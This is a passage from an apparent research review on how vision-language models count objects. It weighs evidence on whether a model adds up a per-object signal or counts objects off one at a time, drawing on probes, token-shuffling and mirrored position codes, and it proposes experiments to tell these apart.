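Combining information from neighbouring patches helps with counting. On images of coloured polygons, Che and colleagues' basic transformer was 17.0 points less accurate for four to ten objects than for one to three. Adding convolutional filters that combine each place with its eight neighbours cut this gap to 0.1 points. Filters that processed each place separately left a gap of 12.9 points, so most of the reduction came from combining neighbours. A mirrored position code gives the encoder the wrong relation between neighbouring patches, which could plausibly impair counting.

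Two further tests could check this explanation. The first mirrors the position code on images of disks, each centred in a patch. These disks look the same when mirrored, so the change should be almost equivalent to flipping the image and should barely affect counting. The second shifts the position code by half the grid. This should also have little effect, because it separates only the neighbours on either side of the middle and leaves most objects whole. If counting fell just as far in these tests, the cause would more likely be a general sensitivity to unusual position codes.

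The encoder mirrors seem to lower accuracy mainly by making it harder to tell objects apart, though failing to recognise what the objects are could also cause some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that even shuffling the encoder's rows and columns lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on attribute questions by only eight points, although they used different questions and images.

### Adding up or counting off

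The language model could turn visual tokens into a number by adding up a signal from each object, so that the strength of the total indicates how many there are. Or it could count off the objects one at a time, keeping a running count.

Che and colleagues work out a simple case of adding up. One attention head attends to $M$ visual tokens, of which $n$ contain one object each and the rest contain background. All objects look alike, as do all background tokens, and an object token gets $r$ times the weight of a background token. The share of attention that goes to objects is then

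$$A(n) = \frac{nr}{M + n(r-1)} .$$

The formula depends on the number of object tokens but not their positions, so shuffling them doesn't change the result. It also shows why larger numbers of objects are harder to count. With 256 tokens and $r = 10$, the second object raises the share by 0.035 and the tenth by only 0.022. The internal vectors for nine and ten objects are therefore closer together than those for one and two, so a small disturbance can more easily turn one count into the other.

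Real objects usually cover several tokens, so adding up the tokens' signals would measure area instead of number. One large cup could count as much as nine small ones. To count correctly, either the encoder must scale the signal so that every object contributes one unit, or the language model must first work out which tokens belong to the same object.

If the language model groups tokens by adjacency, a random shuffle should make it overcount greatly. Suppose three cups each cover a 3 by 3 block of LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid. After a shuffle, the 27 cup tokens form about 25 separate groups on average (counting tokens that share an edge as one group), so the model would count about 25 cups instead of three.

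A model can still count cups one by one after the visual tokens are shuffled if each cup fits in a single token, because going through the tokens in any order passes every cup once. When a cup covers several tokens, the model also has to determine whether each token belongs to a cup it has already counted. Once those tokens are scattered, it may count each piece as a new cup or mistake a new cup for part of an old one.

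| How the model counts | After a shuffle, one token per object | After a shuffle, several tokens per object |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up one unit of signal per object | same count | same count |
| Groups neighbouring tokens and adds up the groups | about the same count | far too many |
| Counts off objects in token order | same count | too many or too few |

A shuffled list is also unlike anything in training, so any of these methods could fail on it. A fall in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which method a model uses.

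### A total spread over the tokens

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small multimodal model and trained it to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. Each stone was the size of one patch. They also trained a probe to detect a black stone in a single token. When applied to all 361 tokens, the probe gave the right total for up to 120 stones, although both it and the model had been trained on at most 49 stones.

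When the researchers masked one to five of the tokens that the probe had marked as stones, the model's answer fell by exactly that number. This shows that each stone's token contributes one to the count. The result is equally consistent with adding up and counting off, because a model that goes through the stones one by one would also miss the masked ones. Since all the stones are the same size, the experiment also can't distinguish a model that adds up stones from one that measures black area.

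In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models, using synthetic images of one to nine shapes on a white background. For the encoder, probes given the average of all the image's tokens worked better throughout than probes given only the last token. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change their average, so a language model that used it could count just as well after a shuffle.

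The language model may not get the count from the average, even though the count is available there. Any single token is also a weak comparison, since the last one represents the bottom right corner, which may be empty in these images. The shapes have a fixed size, so the average could again reflect how much of the image they cover.

*Counting Circuits* raises a sharper objection to such probes, arguing that on very simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input at all. It directs this argument at Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, but the argument applies to any probe that finds the count in plain images of dots or shapes.

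*Counting Circuits* also offers evidence that doesn't depend on probes. It ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. Up to about layer 15, copying the vectors for all the image tokens often changed the answer to the other image's count. In later layers, copying the vector for the last prompt token had this effect instead, most strongly at layer 23. The count therefore seems to be spread over the image tokens at first and then to move to the last token, where the model produces its answer. This is consistent with the model adding up the dots, but it could also be marking them off in the early layers.

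### Signs of counting off

The main evidence that tokens keep a running count comes from *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, which finds that individual tokens contain a "latent positional count" that researchers can extract and transfer to another context. *Counting Circuits* describes the same work as showing that count information accumulates over tokens in causal order. In an image of cups, a token might then encode that its cup is the third so far, and the last cup's token would give the total.

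In the *ResVision* attention traces described earlier, attention similarly moves by roughly one token column per number, but the traces alone don't show that this movement produced the count. A model that writes out "one, two, three" has to go through the objects in some order, and it might use a different method when it answers with a single number.

In one of the traces, attention moves more slowly than the one column per number described above. With 18 objects in 12 tokens, it reached column 10 at the fifteenth number instead of the tenth. That is two thirds of a column per number, the right pace for 18 evenly spaced objects. The model apparently kept up with objects that shared tokens until about the fifteenth and then got stuck.

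In the related test with ten tokens, the model's accuracy fell to 26.7% with ten shapes and to zero with more than ten. The linear probe on the encoder's tokens was right every time. *ResVision* attributes the model's failure to its token-by-token counting.

Adding up could also cause this failure if each token contributed at most one unit, even when it contained two shapes. The wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. With 15 shapes in ten tokens, a model with this limit should answer about ten every time, while a model that loses its place might stop at different numbers.

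### When the count doesn't reach the answer

A model that miscounts after a permutation may still encode the correct count. El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes on the last text token at each layer of the language model. Most types of probe predicted the true count with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false detections) above 80%, but InternVL2-1B answered only 24–30% of the synthetic questions correctly. Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer, and the two kinds used different directions in the internal vectors.

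The researchers then moved InternVL2-1B's internal vector from the number it had given towards the correct one. On images with varied colours and shapes, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while random directions gave no such gain. They had to know the correct answer to choose the direction, so the result shows that this direction can control the answer but doesn't show that the model normally uses it to count.

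Other results also suggest that part of the problem is near the output. Alghisi and colleagues improved counting accuracy by up to 21% by training only the output layer. Pang and colleagues estimated the number of stones from the tokens of Qwen3-VL-32B's encoder with an average error of less than 0.1, but the model's own accuracy was close to zero at 15 stones.

This leaves two possibilities for the encoder mirrors. The mirrored code may prevent the encoder from separating the objects, or the encoder may still represent their number in a form that the language model can't use. A probe trained on normal encoder output could fail on mirrored output for the same reason as the language model, so its failure wouldn't show which possibility is right. If a probe trained on mirrored output found the right count in photographs with objects of varying size, the encoder output would still contain the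 number of objects.

### Too many or too few

Literature searches found no study that reports counting accuracy separately after visual tokens are randomly shuffled, or whether models then overcount or undercount. LLaVA-1.5's CV-Bench 2D score barely changed when Qi and colleagues shuffled the tokens, but that score combines counting with spatial relations. LLaVA-1.5 also has little counting accuracy to lose. In *Counting Circuits*, it counted correctly on only 24.1% of images with one to ten black dots. Alam and colleagues found counting losses, but those came from retraining models.

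Researchers rarely report whether models overcount or undercount, even for ordinary images. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models by absolute error, squared error and the share of counts close enough to the truth, none of which distinguishes the two. Where researchers do report the direction of errors, it depends on the model and the prompt. Qwen3-VL-32B both overcounted and undercounted by large amounts on the Go boards, while *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) describes severe undercounting by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model given detailed prompts. A study of shuffled tokens would therefore have to compare each model's errors with those it makes when the tokens are in their original order.

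Default answers could distort such a comparison. When Pang and colleagues gave their small model more stones than it had learned to count, its answers clustered at 49 (the largest number in its visual training) and at small numbers such as five and six. If a shuffle caused the same clustering, the model would seem to overcount when images had few objects and undercount when they had many. Researchers would need to look at the full distribution of answers for each true count.

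A suitable test would shuffle the tokens after the encoder and compare objects that fit in one token with objects that cover several. The model should give a number rather than choose from options, because CV-Bench's options lie close to the right answer and would hide an error such as counting three cups as 25. Alghisi and colleagues found that the arrangement of objects affects counting even in ordinary images, so the test would also need images in which whole objects have actually been moved.

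If the counts stayed right for both object sizes, the language model would not need neighbouring tokens to separate objects. If it greatly overcounted only the objects that cover several tokens, that would suggest it groups tokens by adjacency. To test whether the model adds up the objects or counts them off in token order, researchers could extract the latent count from individual object tokens before and after the shuffle. If it counts off, a cup that moves from third to first among the cups in the list should change its count from three to one. If it only adds up, the cup's token should contribute the same amount in any position.
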